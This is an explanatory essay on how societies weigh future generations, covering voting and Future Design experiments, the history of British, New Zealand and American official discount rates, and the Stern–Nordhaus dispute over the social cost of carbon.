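The safe limit for using a real resource is seldom known exactly. Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, repeated the experiment with 415 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The safe limit was now 40 units, but half the pools went to groups who knew only that it lay between 30 and 50. Groups that knew the limit replenished the pool 16.7% of the time without voting and 87.5% of the time with it, compared with 23.1% and 84.6%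 for groups that knew only the range.

In a post about the original experiment, a writer on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog had asked whether voting made people feel more responsible for the future or merely empowered those who already did. Balmford and colleagues addressed part of this question by simulating votes from the decisions of people who had chosen individually. Any improvement beyond the simulated result in groups that really voted had to come from people behaving differently.

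| Share of simulated pools replenished in each generation | Known limit | Uncertain limit |
|---|---|---|
| Individual choice | 19.1% | 8.1% |
| The same choices, counted as votes | 32.8% | 55.8% |
| Real voting | 90.3% | 78.3% |

When the limit was known, most of the improvement came from people asking for less when they knew the vote would bind everyone. When the limit was uncertain, most of it came from the counting rule, which stopped a few greedy members from deciding the outcome. These results cannot show whether voters felt more responsible, since people may have asked for less only because they expected others to do the same. The stakes were also small. Each unit was worth 5 cents, so a member who took 8 units instead of 20 gave up 60 cents.

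Oliver Hauser worked on both studies, so the second is a follow-up, not an independent replication. Both let citizens vote directly on how much to take, which few public funds do. Balmford and colleagues cite earlier work in which cooperation fell when elected representatives decided for their voters. However, the original study also compared 128 countries and found that more democratic ones had more sustainable energy policies, after allowing for income, inequality and other differences. This is what one would expect if the laboratory result carried over, but countries differ in too many ways for it to show that voting was the cause.

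### Choosing for people who differ in patience

Each group in the pool game made only one decision, so it had no earlier plan to reverse. *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014) tested whether people who choose for others reverse their plans, as the theory of group choice predicts. Sixty participants at the University of California, Los Angeles, made 38 choices, each setting the payments for a group of three. At the end of each round, the computer paired participants at random and paid each one according to the other's choice.

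Jackson and Yariv used coloured tokens to stand for three dates, so nobody had to wait for money. They gave the members of each group different exchange rates, so that a token for a later date was worth much less to an impatient member. In one choice, an early reward was worth 105 cents each to an impatient member and a patient one. A larger, later reward was worth 32 cents to the impatient member and 144 to the patient one, so the early reward had the higher total, 210 cents against 176. In another choice, both rewards came one date later. The smaller reward was then worth 21 cents to the impatient member and 95 to the patient one, and the larger was worth 6 and 130, so the larger reward had the higher total, 136 cents against 116.

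More than a third of the participants chose the early reward in the first case and the larger one in the second. This pattern is present bias, because these people would change their minds as the dates drew near. Across all such pairs of choices, 75% of the participants showed present bias and only one of the 60 was consistent. The rest erred in the opposite direction or followed no clear pattern. If people had chosen at random, the probability of finding so many with present bias would have been about 1 in 10^28.

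The participants were choosing for other people and no payment was delayed, so temptation did not cause these reversals. Just under a third chose as if they were only adding up the payments, and the others also gave some weight to equality. A planner who cared only about equality would have taken the early reward both times in the example above, because it left a smaller gap between the members. Trying to be fair to people with different levels of patience was enough to produce present bias in most participants.

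The experiment therefore confirms an effect of adding up preferences, but it does not measure how impatient real committees are. Jackson and Yariv chose the exchange rates, and some of the differences were extreme. The impatient member in the example valued each date at a fifth of the one before. In a finance committee whose members discounted at 1% and 3%, the same effect would exist but would take decades to become large. Each participant also decided alone, without a committee's bargaining and argument. In separate sessions where participants voted, majorities were often inconsistent, as the theory predicts.

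### Speaking for people not yet born

Japanese researchers have tried to change what a committee wants by giving one member a different role. In *Future Design*, the economist Saijo (2019) describes proposing a "Ministry of the Future", whose members would come from the present generation but negotiate with it on behalf of a later one. A listener replied that the Iroquois, a Native American people, already made decisions from the viewpoint of the seventh generation to come.

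Saijo and colleagues ran the first experiment in 2014 with students at Kochi University of Technology. Groups of three had ten minutes to choose between 3,600 yen and 2,700 yen and agree how to share the money. If they took the larger sum, both options shrank by 900 yen for every later group. In some chains of groups, one member had the job of negotiating on behalf of later groups but received a share of the money like everyone else.

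Of the 35 groups with a member who spoke for the future, 21 (60%) chose the sustainable option, compared with 7 of the 25 groups (28%) without one. About 54% of the other members in those 35 groups ended up supporting the sustainable option, compared with 28% of individuals in the ordinary groups. Three in ten of the people who spoke for the future still ended up favouring the larger sum. The 60 groups belonged to only 12 chains, and each group could see on a whiteboard what earlier groups had chosen, so the evidence is weaker than 60 independent decisions would be.

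The method failed in its next setting, Dhaka, Bangladesh. *Future design* (Saijo 2025), a review of a decade of this work, reports that about 30% of groups there chose the sustainable option whether or not someone represented the future. The researchers then asked every participant to imagine belonging to the next group and say what that group would want, before returning to the present and choosing again. If the two answers differed, the three members decided by majority vote. Under this procedure, more than 80% chose the sustainable option.

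The redesign may have worked partly because it made selfishness awkward. A person who has just said what the next group would want must openly go against those wishes to take the larger sum, and can probably guess which answer the researchers hope for. The same pressure might help a real committee, but members who acted from embarrassment might return to their old choices once nobody asked them to imagine the future.

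Publicity may also help. In an experiment in Nepal, according to Saijo, 64% of participants chose the sustainable option in the ordinary version, and 85% did when the researchers published the reasons for each decision and kept them for later generations. Without any special procedure, the sustainable share in Kochi was 28%, 36 points lower than in Nepal. That gap is larger than the 32 points that the imaginary future person added in Kochi. A procedure that works well in one town may therefore achieve little in another, and a fairly patient community may need it less.

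Newer experiments support some of these findings. *When money is not enough* (Testori, 2026) reports two experiments, with 1,167 and 1,093 participants, in which people shared a resource. They were more likely to reach a sustainable outcome when they knew that their decisions would affect a future generation. The ordinary groups in Kochi already knew this, so the imaginary future person must have added something beyond awareness. In a seminar abstract from the University of Graz, Klaudijo Klaser describes an experiment in which 180 participants each received one of three accounts of the future. Sustainable outcomes were hard to reach through individual action alone, as in the pool game without voting.

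Klaser also helped to design a stricter test, a fully computerised experiment planned in *Future Design in the Laboratory* (Guida, Klaser and Mittone, 2023). Every member imagines belonging to the next group, sends the others a short message from that viewpoint, and then decides individually. This removes the face-to-face discussion in which one persuasive speaker can sway two listeners, and should help to show how much of the original effect depended on it.

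### From one session to a century

Small differences in reliability per generation become large over many generations. If each group in the pool game stands for a four-year parliament, a century contains 25 of them. In the first voting simulation, 84% of pools survived 15 generations, which implies a success rate of about 98.8% per generation. At that rate, a pool has a 75% chance of lasting the century. At the 90.3% that Balmford and colleagues found with a known limit, its chance is only 8%.

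Even the better figure depends on every parliament keeping the vote. The experimenters enforced it, and no group could abolish it, exempt two of its members or borrow against the next group's pool. A real parliament can usually do all of this. The participants also faced no war or recession, and none of them had to keep up a sacrifice for years while a candidate campaigned to end it.

The town of Yahaba, in northern Japan, has gone furthest in using the Japanese method outside the laboratory. In 2015 it became the first municipality to adopt Future Design comprehensively, according to Saijo, and other places, including Kyoto and Matsumoto, have since used it. This shows that officials find the method practical. But Saijo invented it, and the number of towns using it doesn't measure how their decisions changed. A stronger test would compare Yahaba's spending with that of similar towns over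 several elections, especially once no one on its council had ever played the part of a future resident.

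## Government appraisal rules: what treasuries chose and how long it lasted

HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, has set an official discount rate for public investment since 1967. Its record covers several recessions and many changes of government, so it is better evidence of durability than any laboratory session. The Treasury's first rates gave almost no weight to people living a century later.

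### From 8% to 3.5%

In 1967 a White Paper on the nationalised industries set a "test discount rate" of 8%, which the government raised to 10% in 1969. By about 1980 the official rate was 5%, though officials often used 7% in practice, and in about 1989 it rose to 6%. Freeman and Groom trace the early history of the rate to the Treasury's worry that nationalised industries were earning less than private companies. A high rate made it harder for a state railway, for example, to justify a project that a private firm would have turned down. The government could adopt the 10% rate without taking a view on distant descendants, but at that rate £1 million due in a century had a present value of £73.

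| From | Official British rate | Value today of £1 million due in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 8% | £450 |
| 1969 | 10% | £73 |
| About 1980 | 5% | £7,600 |
| About 1989 | 6% | £2,900 |
| 2003 | 3.5%, falling to 2.5% | £51,000 |
| 2026, as recommended | 3%, falling to 2.25% | £78,000 |

In 2003 the Treasury changed both its discount rate and the reasoning behind it. According to HM Treasury, officials had previously used an opportunity cost rate. The new rate came from the Ramsey rule and was the sum of 0.5% for pure time preference (δ), 2% for the wealth effect and 1% for the risk of catastrophe.

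The resulting 3.5% applied only to the first 30 years, after which officials used 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% from then on. To value a £1 million benefit due in 100 years, they would divide it by 1.035 thirty times, by 1.03 forty-five times and by 1.025 twenty-five times, which gives about £51,000. A constant 3.5% would have given about £32,000, so the declining rates added more than half to the value. Many other governments later copied the declining schedule, according to Freeman and Groom.

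The 3.5% rate lasted 23 years. A Labour government introduced it, Conservative prime ministers kept it after 2010, and it stayed in place through the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. According to HM Treasury, new versions of the Green Book in 2018, 2020, 2022 and February 2026 left the headline rate unchanged.

The rate lasted partly because of inertia. The growth figure in the formula, 2% a year, was the average for 1949 to 1999, and the Treasury was still using it in 2026, long after growth had slowed. Replacing it with 1.5% would by itself have cut the rate to 3%.

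Officials also faced little pressure to raise the rate. For much of the 2010s, inflation-linked British government bonds had negative real yields, while the official rate without its catastrophe allowance was 2.5%. Officials were discounting the future far more heavily than investors in those bonds were. The British record shows that a government can keep a moderately high rate when borrowing costs are low, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a government would keep a low rate once borrowing became expensive.

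### A second calculation without impatience

In 2008, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on "intergenerational wealth transfers" required officials appraising very long projects to repeat their calculation with δ at zero as a check. The case for such a check is that impatience may be reasonable when people weigh their own present against their own future, but is harder to defend when the costs fall on others. This was the closest the British government came to the position of Sidgwick and Ramsey, although it applied only to a supplementary figure.

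The second schedule, a special calculation made in 2008 for the sake of future generations, began at 3% and fell to 2.57% after 30 years and 2.14% after 75. On those rates, £1 million due in a century was worth about £77,000, compared with £51,000 on the standard schedule. Freeman and Groom's main recommendation, 18 years later, was a set of rates for ordinary projects that give nearly the same value, £78,000, although they reached it without reducing δ.

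Leaving out a δ of 0.5% should lower every rate by half a percentage point, but each rate in the second schedule was about six-sevenths of the standard one. The gap was half a point at first, 0.36 points after year 75 and 0.14 points after year 300. The Treasury was in effect assuming that δ declined further into the future. The check therefore changed the yearly rate least at the longest horizons, where a constant δ would have reduced present values most.

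In 2018 the Treasury also set a separate rate of 1.5% for health and limited present-value calculations to 125 years. It reasoned that the 2% wealth effect should not apply to health, because an extra year of healthy life does not become less valuable as people get richer.

That limit hardly affects a project with steady benefits. If a project yielded the same amount every year forever, the years after 125 would contribute only about 5% of its value on the 2003 schedule. But a harm that begins in year 126 is left out of the calculation, however large it is. The published schedule still had rates for years beyond 300, so the rates alone did not show that ordinary calculations no longer counted anything after year 125.

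### What the 2026 review changed

A wider review of the Green Book in 2025 found that several stakeholders were concerned about discounting, according to HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026). The government then commissioned Freeman and Groom, who reported on 30 June 2026 and recommended discount rates of 3% for the first 30 years, 2.5% for years 31 to 75 and 2.25% for years 76 to 125.

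| Part of the headline rate | Before | Freeman and Groom |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Wealth effect (μ × growth) | 1 × 2% = 2% | 1.25 × 1.5% = 1.875% |
| Chance of a severe economic disaster | none | −0.5% |
| Rounding after comparison with other evidence | none | +0.125% |
| Allowance for risk | 1% | 1% |
| Total | 3.5% | 3% |

The cut comes entirely from the new allowance for disasters, not from greater patience. Growth is lower, but a higher μ cancels most of the effect and rounding cancels the rest. A small chance that people will be much poorer in future makes money put aside for them worth more, so a cautious society should save more.

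Freeman and Groom thought that both 0 and 0.5% were plausible values of δ. They noted that some accounts of welfare require zero and that good estimates of what the public wants are scarce. They kept 0.5% on the basis of expert opinion and the available evidence. Their proposed schedule raised the present value of £1 million due in a century from £51,000 to £78,000. Also setting δ at zero would have made a larger difference, raising it to about £127,000.

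The allowance for risk stayed at 1%, but its justification changed. It had covered extinction, individual deaths and the chance of a project becoming obsolete, with no stated amount for each. In the longer companion to their report, *Technical Annexes Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), Freeman and Groom concluded that the old allowance overstated the risk of complete societal collapse. They now treat the 1% as a premium for projects whose benefits tend to be larger when the economy is doing well. A new commuter line, for instance, may carry the most passengers in a boom, when an extra pound matters less to the people who gain it.

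This premium counts for more than δ over long periods. In 100 years, discounting at 1% a year removes 63% of a benefit's value, while 0.5% removes 39%. Estimates of the premium range from 0.5% in Freeman and Groom's welfare model to 1.9% from financial markets, with survey responses closer to 1%. Under an older theorem by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind, a government can ignore its risks because it spreads them so widely. If the reviewers had accepted this theorem, their headline rate would have been 2%. The weight Britain gives to the next century thus depends heavily on a technical judgement about risk that few people would recognise as a decision about future generations.

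The same reasoning implies a negative premium for a few projects. Freeman and Groom set it at −0.5% for pandemic preparedness and other "social insurance", which produced their lower rate. The rate would begin at 1.5%, fall to 1% after 30 years and to 0.75% after 75. A benefit of £1 million in a century would then be worth £339,000 today, more than four times its value in an ordinary project. Every department would want its projects to qualify, so the reviewers wanted the Treasury to grant the lower rate only in exceptional cases. Its effect would depend on how strictly future officials enforced that limit.

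For periods beyond 125 years, Freeman and Groom recommended replacing the standard rate with "explicit welfare analysis", in which officials estimate directly how a project would affect people's wellbeing. Small errors in the rate compound over time, so a rate that is half a point too high undervalues a benefit by a factor of 1.6 after 100 years and 4.5 after 300. They would also use welfare analysis for nuclear decommissioning and for projects large enough to change the economy's growth. The IFoA, the professional body for British actuaries, had raised a similar concern. Its *Shaping the future under uncertainty* describes its work on whether existing methods suit such projects and reflect their effects on future generations.

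This approach makes more of the assumptions visible, but anyone who adds up wellbeing over several centuries must still choose δ, which determines how much a person in 2300 counts compared with a person today. Under the old system, the Treasury settled this once, in a published table. If each project has its own analysis, a department could choose the value that suits its case, unless the Treasury fixes one in advance.

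The reviewers' replacement for the δ = 0 calculation, a year-by-year list of undiscounted benefits, has a related weakness. A minister would find it easier to understand from the list than from a present value that a scheme costs people £100 million now and brings their great-grandchildren £400 million. But the minister would have no single figure to compare with other schemes, so they could praise the long-term benefits and approve something else. The old calculation at least put the value of giving later generations more weight in the same units as the main result.

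### What ministers adopted, and why

The government announced the cut to 3% on 4 September 2026, eight weeks before it published its full response. Parashuraman reported for Reuters that the change was part of a plan to boost investment across the country, and that the Treasury wanted transport, housing and social infrastructure to get a "fairer hearing". The Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the new rate in the Budget on 28 October. According to the University of York, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part.

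Regional investment was a large part of the politics behind the change. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* (2026) lists as its first problem that appraisal gave too little emphasis to the needs of particular places. Alongside the lower rate, the Treasury began testing appraisals of whole areas in Plymouth, Liverpool, Birmingham and Port Talbot. A minister who wants to build more in those places now has a reason to support a lower rate, even if they care little about people living a century from now. That makes the change easier to pass, but it also gives a later minister with other priorities less reason to defend it.

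The timing is more impressive, because ministers were clearly not just following the market. They lowered the rate after borrowing had become more expensive, having left it alone when real yields were negative. Hayden Holmes, a health economist, pointed out in York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift* that the government cut its rate to 3% when five-year bonds yielded about 5%. The gap is smaller than it looks, because bond yields include inflation and the official rate does not. In real terms, longer bonds yielded about 2%, the same as the risk-free part of the new rate.

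They may follow it more closely in future. Freeman and Groom wanted the Treasury to bring the next five-yearly review forward if growth forecasts changed substantially. They suggested that officials check for a large gap between the official rate and real bond yields when deciding this. Regular reviews would prevent another 23 years with an outdated growth figure, but they would also make the weight given to the far future less stable, even if δ stayed the same. If expected growth rose to 3% a year, the reviewers' formula would give a headline rate of about 4.75%.

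### How prices can do the work of a lower rate

A government can favour the future without lowering its discount rate, by assuming that some benefits will become more valuable. HM Treasury's *Environmental discount rate review conclusion* summarises a review that considered a separate discount rate for nature, but recommended increasing the prices assigned to environmental benefits over time instead. The reasoning is that people will pay more for what wild places provide as incomes rise and those places become scarcer.

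Freeman and Groom supported this approach and suggested that the price of nature's services should rise as fast as income. Suppose a wetland will provide flood protection and clean water worth £1 million, at today's prices, in 100 years. If the price rises by 1.5% a year, those services will be worth £4.4 million by then. The recommended schedule discounts that to £345,000 today, slightly more than a social insurance project would get. The wetland's effective discount rate is about 1%, which would not appear in any table of official rates.

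They proposed the same method for health, to replace the separate 1.5% rate. If the value of a healthy year rises by 2% a year and officials discount it at 3.5%, its present value falls by about 1.5% a year, the same as under the separate rate. With a discount rate of 3%, it would fall by only about 1% a year, so abolishing the separate rate could give future health more weight.

A practical disadvantage of rising prices is that officials have to apply them separately to each kind of benefit. Freeman and Groom found that only some departments already do so, and that departments were inconsistent in using a related adjustment, which gives more weight to benefits for poorer people. If an analyst leaves out the price adjustment, the wetland's value falls from £345,000 to £78,000, and a minister who sees only the final figure is unlikely to notice.

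### New Zealand's larger cut

New Zealand changed its rates much more sharply. For non-commercial projects, its Treasury replaced a default rate of 5% in October 2024 with one that starts at 2% and later falls to 1%. At 5%, NZ$1 million due in a century is worth NZ$7,600 today. Under the new schedule it is worth at least NZ$138,000, its value at a constant 2%. The change therefore multiplied the weight of a benefit a century away by at least 18, compared with about 1.5 for the British change.

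The reform began partly with an official outside the finance ministry. In a letter to the Treasury, the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment (2024) recalled having recommended a review of discounting in December 2021. The review took almost three years, which the Commissioner considered time well spent. A National-led government replaced a Labour one during that time, so the change had enough support, or attracted little enough attention, to survive an election before it took effect.

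New Zealand's purpose is also clearer than in the Dutch case, because its Treasury had reviewed its social rate of time preference. Commercial projects still had a different rate, so officials were not simply responding to cheap borrowing.

A government with two discount rates has to decide which activities get which rate. *Public Sector Discounting*, a 2025 presentation from the research institute Motu, proposes that the government discount market activities as a private investor would and use a lower rate for some non-market ones, such as cleaning up a river. For some of these, the rate would also decline from one generation to the next. Its example is a person who cares more about their young grandchildren having access to a clean river than about having access themselves in old age, even in the same year. This preference is a reason to treat generations differently from periods in one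 person's life, which can't be done with a single δ.

But many projects are partly commercial. A reservoir can supply paying customers, prevent floods and provide habitat for birds. If its sponsors can choose the category, they will choose the one with the more favourable rate. Britain's reviewers wanted to avoid this by giving nearly all projects the same rate and accounting for their differences through prices, though their social insurance category would create the same problem on a smaller scale.

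New Zealand's rate is only two years old, so it is too early to know how long it will last. The United States adopted a 2% rate in 2023, and a new administration abandoned it in 2025. *Technical Annexes Green Book Discount Rate Review* notes that governments that have studied discounting carefully often reach different conclusions. The evidence seems to leave room for choice, and a later New Zealand government could defend a higher rate as easily as this one defended 2%.

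### Whether the rates decided anything

A lower discount rate makes nearly every long-lived project look better, but it does not give a government more money to spend. If the capital budget is fixed, one project can gain funding only if another loses it, so the rate matters when it changes the projects' ranking.

Suppose a department can afford only one of two schemes, each costing £100 million. A road improvement would bring benefits of £8 million a year for 30 years, and a flood barrier £5 million a year for 100 years. On the 2003 schedule, the road's benefits are worth £147 million and the barrier's £144 million, so the department would choose the road. On the schedule recommended in 2026, the road's benefits are worth £157 million and the barrier's £166 million, so it would choose the barrier. The choice changes only because the two schemes were close in value. If the barrier brought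 £4.5 million a year, the road's benefits would be worth more on both schedules.

The δ = 0 calculation could change even fewer decisions. It raised the value of steady benefits over a century by about 14%. If the department approved any scheme that covered its cost, the second calculation could change the decision only for schemes that returned between 87p and £1 per pound spent under the first. If all the benefits arrived in year 100, the range would be 66p to £1. Even within these ranges, officials only had to explain the difference between the two results.

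Freeman and Groom's summary does not cite any decision that the calculation changed. They argued against it on principle, so the omission does not prove that it never had an effect. But the calculation had been in the guidance for 18 years, and any flood defences or forests it had saved would have been an obvious argument for keeping it. The British government appears to have adopted a near-zero δ in the form that constrained its decisions least.

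Some governments publish schedules that let officials adjust the discount rate to each project's risk, but Freeman and Groom heard that take-up was "patchy at best", including in departments that would have benefited from a lower rate. If officials do not claim a lower rate that would make their own projects look better, they are unlikely to give much attention to a voluntary calculation on behalf of people who do not yet exist.

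The discount rate has more influence where officials compare the result with a fixed limit. NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the health service in England, weighs the cost of a treatment against the health it brings. If a treatment gives a patient 40 years of good health, those years count as 21 when discounted at 3.5% and as 30 at 1.5%, so the health service could justify a price 40% higher at the lower rate. Stuart Mealing, who has experience of NICE's rare disease committee, told the York Health Economics Consortium that discounting underlies every trade-off the members make. But the Treasury's new rate does not automatically apply to NICE, and Holmes thought the basis for NICE's own rate was unclear.

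Discounting can also make a government's long-term promises look cheap. In 2025 Britain signed an agreement to transfer the Chagos Islands to Mauritius and pay to use a military base there for 99 years. A minister confirmed in UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026), a written answer to an opposition MP, that officials had valued the agreement at the Green Book rate. The minister also said that the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's independent fiscal forecaster, had confirmed that the assumptions were reasonable.

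An agreement to pay £100 million a year, after inflation, for 99 years adds up to £9.9 billion. The present value of those payments is £2.9 billion on the 2003 schedule and £3.3 billion on the recommended one. Lowering the discount rate makes the sea wall look more valuable, but it also raises the reported cost of every long lease, pension and guarantee the government signs. Ministers therefore have a reason to want a low rate for the projects they hope to build and a high one for the bills they leave to their successors. Freeman and Groom recommended a single rate for both, which at least makes it harder for ministers to pick the rate that suits each purpose.

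## Climate policy: the dispute over the rate from the Stern Review to 2026

Disputes over discount rates in climate policy have led to lawsuits and presidential orders. Carbon dioxide emitted today does damage for centuries, so the estimated cost of emitting it depends heavily on how much a government discounts future harm. Economists call this estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the present value, in money, of the damage done by emitting one more tonne.

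### Stern's rate and Nordhaus's reply

The British government published the Stern Review in autumn 2006. Its chief author was Nicholas Stern, then head of the Government Economic Service. The review's discount rate of 1.4% was the sum of a δ of 0.1%, which allowed only for the chance of human extinction, and a μ of 1 multiplied by growth of 1.3% a year. Stern's team concluded that unchecked climate change would cost the equivalent of at least 5% of world output every year, "now and forever", and perhaps 20%.

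The Yale economist William Nordhaus replied within weeks in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006). He agreed that governments should put a price on carbon and thought the review's results pointed in the right direction, but he attributed their size to the discount rate. In one of the review's high-damage scenarios, climate change reduces output by less than 1% in 2050, 2.9% in 2100 and 13.8% in 2200. The review converted these losses into an average annual loss of 14.4%, starting immediately.

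The conversion works because the review gave so much weight to very distant years. If μ is 1 and the population is constant, a planner with a δ of 0.1% gives 82% of the future's total weight to years more than two centuries away. With a δ of 3%, those years get about 0.25%.

Nordhaus argued that δ and μ should together match observed returns and growth. If capital earns 5% a year and consumption grows at 2%, a μ of 1 implies a δ of 3%. A planner who prefers a δ of zero must raise μ to 2.5 to reach the same 5%. Nordhaus used DICE, his model of the climate and the economy, to test how these choices affect carbon prices. The prices below are per tonne of carbon dioxide, converted from his figures per ton of carbon.

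| Calculation | δ | μ | Carbon price |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE with Nordhaus's usual values | 3%, slowly falling | 1 | $4.70 |
| DICE with Stern's δ | 0.1% | 1 | $43 |
| DICE with Stern's δ and a higher μ | 0.1% | 2.25 | $5.30 |
| The Stern Review's own estimate | 0.1% | 1 | $85 |

Changing δ alone raised the price about ninefold, but raising μ as well brought it almost back to its starting level. A government could therefore give people in 2200 equal weight and still cut emissions slowly, because it expected them to be rich. The review projected that consumption per person would grow from $7,600 to $94,000 by 2200, and to $81,000 even in the high-damage scenario. In the journal version of his critique, *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), Nordhaus blamed the combination of a near-zero δ with the review's particular measure of wellbeing.

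A μ of 2.25 is hard to defend as a description of what societies want. It means an extra dollar does almost five times as much good for someone with half the income. A government that believed this would send far more money to the world's poor than any government does. The low carbon price also depends on continued growth. If growth fell to 0.5% a year, a δ of 0.1% and a μ of 2.25 would give a rate of about 1.2%, lower than Stern's.

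Nordhaus also tried to show that a near-zero δ leads to absurd decisions. He imagined a "wrinkle" in the climate that would reduce output by 0.01% every year from 2200 onwards. On the review's assumptions, people today should pay about $7 trillion, or 15% of a year's world consumption, to prevent it. A simple calculation with a constant population gives about 8%, which is still a lot to pay to avoid losing one dollar in every 10,000. A defender of the review could answer that the loss falls on everyone who lives after 2200, and that with a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, humanity can expect to last another thousand years.

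Even if the wrinkle had only a 10% chance of happening, it would still be worth spending about $1 trillion to prevent it, and nearly as much if it began in 2400. Nordhaus thought planners using such a low rate would overreact to every change in a speculative forecast. He warned that a military power might even start a war to prevent a shift in the balance of power two centuries away. Any society that gave the far future full weight would face this difficulty. It could postpone irreversible decisions until its forecasts improved, although delay can also be irreversible when carbon dioxide is accumulating.

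Other critics objected to the review's ethics. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, complained that the review ignored the view that people may give priority to those closest to them. They thought this view was probably nearer to public opinion around the world.

### Whether other investments would do more for later generations

The main argument for a higher rate is again opportunity cost. If cutting emissions returns 2% a year in avoided damage while research and education return 5%, a low rate diverts money from investments that would leave later generations richer.

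Nordhaus therefore favoured a "climate-policy ramp", in which countries would at first invest mainly in equipment, skills and technology, including low-carbon technology, and would cut emissions more sharply as they became richer. With his usual values, the best policy in DICE reduced emissions by 6% in 2005, 14% in 2050 and 25% in 2100. With Stern's δ, it reduced them by 50% in 2015. A government that applied Stern's δ to all its decisions, not only to climate policy, would also have to raise saving. Nordhaus calculated that the world's net saving rate would nearly double and consumption would fall by about 14%, or $6 trillion a year.

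This argument is sound if the money not spent on emissions goes into better investments. But a company that escapes the cost of a pollution rule may pay the money to shareholders, who spend it. Even if people invest it, their descendants may not be able to buy back everything a warmer climate has destroyed. The 5% is also an average of past returns, and climate damage could reduce future ones.

Some economists would use a low discount rate for climate policy and a higher one for everything else. Nordhaus considered this a roundabout way of limiting warming. He argued that a government that wants to keep warming below a dangerous threshold should adopt the limit directly, which would be more efficient and easier for the public to understand. Such a limit, like a radiation standard, would not need a discount rate.

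### Weitzman's argument from uncertainty

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman took a third position in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007). He was sceptical of the formal analysis behind the low rate, but thought economists were much less sure of the right rate than they usually admitted.

The averaging argument for declining discount rates also applies to this dispute. Someone who thought Stern's 1.4% and a market return of 5% equally likely to be right should discount damage a century away at about 2.1%, and so act more like Stern than like Nordhaus.

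Weitzman also thought the danger of very large losses might justify some of the review's conclusions better than its choice of δ did. If climate change could leave people poorer than they are today, cutting emissions is a form of insurance, like the pandemic preparedness for which the British reviewers recommended a lower rate. People can want such insurance whatever they think distant generations are owed.

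Economists dispute how much this adds to the carbon price. Nordhaus estimated in 2011 that including uncertainty raised the social cost of carbon by only about 8%, and he still considered the discount rate the major open issue. But a model can include only the disasters its builder has thought of, and Weitzman worried about risks that are hard to quantify.

### American rates from 1972 to 2023

In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues guidance on discounting in Circular A-94, which covers federal spending, and Circular A-4, which covers regulations. The rates in these circulars fell for half a century, then rose abruptly.

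| Year | Guidance | Value today of $1 million of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 10% | $73 |
| 1992 | 7% | $1,150 |
| 2003 | Both 3% and 7% | $52,000 and $1,150 |
| 2010 | 3% as the central rate for carbon | $52,000 |
| 2017 | Both 3% and 7% for carbon | $52,000 and $1,150 |
| 2021 | 3% for carbon again | $52,000 |
| 2023 | 2% | $138,000 |
| January 2025 | Both 3% and 7% | $52,000 and $1,150 |
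| May 2025 | No money value for climate damage unless the law requires it | Usually nothing |

The early rates came from private returns. Joseph Cordes, an economist who reviewed OMB's 2023 proposals, notes in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026) that the 10% rate was a return after tax and inflation. Adding back a 35% tax and 3% inflation gives a market return of about 18%, which he thought far too high for this century.

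From 2003, agencies had to discount the effects of a regulation at both 3% and 7%. The lower rate represented what consumers earn on safe savings, and the higher one the return on private investment that a regulation might displace. For damage a century away, the present value at 3% is about 45 times the present value at 7%. A climate rule's benefits could therefore far exceed its costs at the lower rate and fall short of them at the higher one.

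In 2007 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals rejected a fuel-efficiency rule because officials had failed to consider the cost of carbon pollution, which made it harder for the government to ignore that cost. President Obama set up a working group of federal agencies in 2009 to produce a common estimate. The group published its first figures in 2010, using 3% as the central discount rate. By 2016 the estimate was $36 a tonne, according to Harvard EELP's *The Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases (Carbon Dioxide, Methane, Nitrous Oxide)* (2017), a running record of federal decisions. Also in 2016, another appeals court upheld the use of the figure in an efficiency standard for refrigerators.

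President Trump disbanded the group in March 2017 and withdrew its estimates. Agencies returned to the 2003 rates and counted only damage inside the United States when they relaxed rules on power stations, cars and methane. Both changes lowered the estimated benefits of cutting emissions, so the discount rate explains only part of the drop. But in January 2020 the Department of Energy still released efficiency standards that largely followed the disbanded group's method and included damage abroad.

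President Biden revived the group on his first day in office in 2021. Its interim estimate of $51 a tonne was the Obama-era figure adjusted for inflation, still calculated at 3%. In November 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a new central estimate of $190 for a tonne emitted in 2020, using a rate that begins at 2%. *Circular A-4: Practical Advances in Discounting for Policy Decisions* (2025), an article on the new guidance, reports that moving from 3% to 2% can by itself more than double the social cost of carbon. The EPA's estimate was 3.7 times the interim one because the agency had also revised its methods and many other assumptions.

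OMB issued its new Circular A-4 in the same month. The draft had proposed a default rate of 1.7% (Febrizio, Hay and Xie 2025, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*), but the final version raised this to 2%. OMB made similar changes to Circular A-94, so the new, lower rate was meant for spending as well as regulation.

### A market average rather than a moral choice

Economists at Biden's White House explained in February 2024 that the 2% rate was a 30-year average of the real yield on ten-year Treasury bonds, with a small adjustment for how officials measure inflation. It had little to do with the moral case for a δ near zero. Later updates were to be automatic, so the rate could rise even if nobody in government had become less concerned about the future. For example, if real yields averaged 1% for fifteen years and 4% for the next fifteen, the formula would give 2.5%.

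The EPA's carbon estimate used a version of the Ramsey rule. Economists can choose the rule's δ to fit the bond market too, although including a δ makes the rule look more like a moral judgement. *A Discounting Rule for the Social Cost of Carbon*, by Newell, Pizer and Prest, proposes choosing values for the formula that match current interest rates and the long-run behaviour of rates. A δ chosen this way is mostly a summary of interest rates and growth, and it could change even if officials' view of how much future people matter stayed the same.

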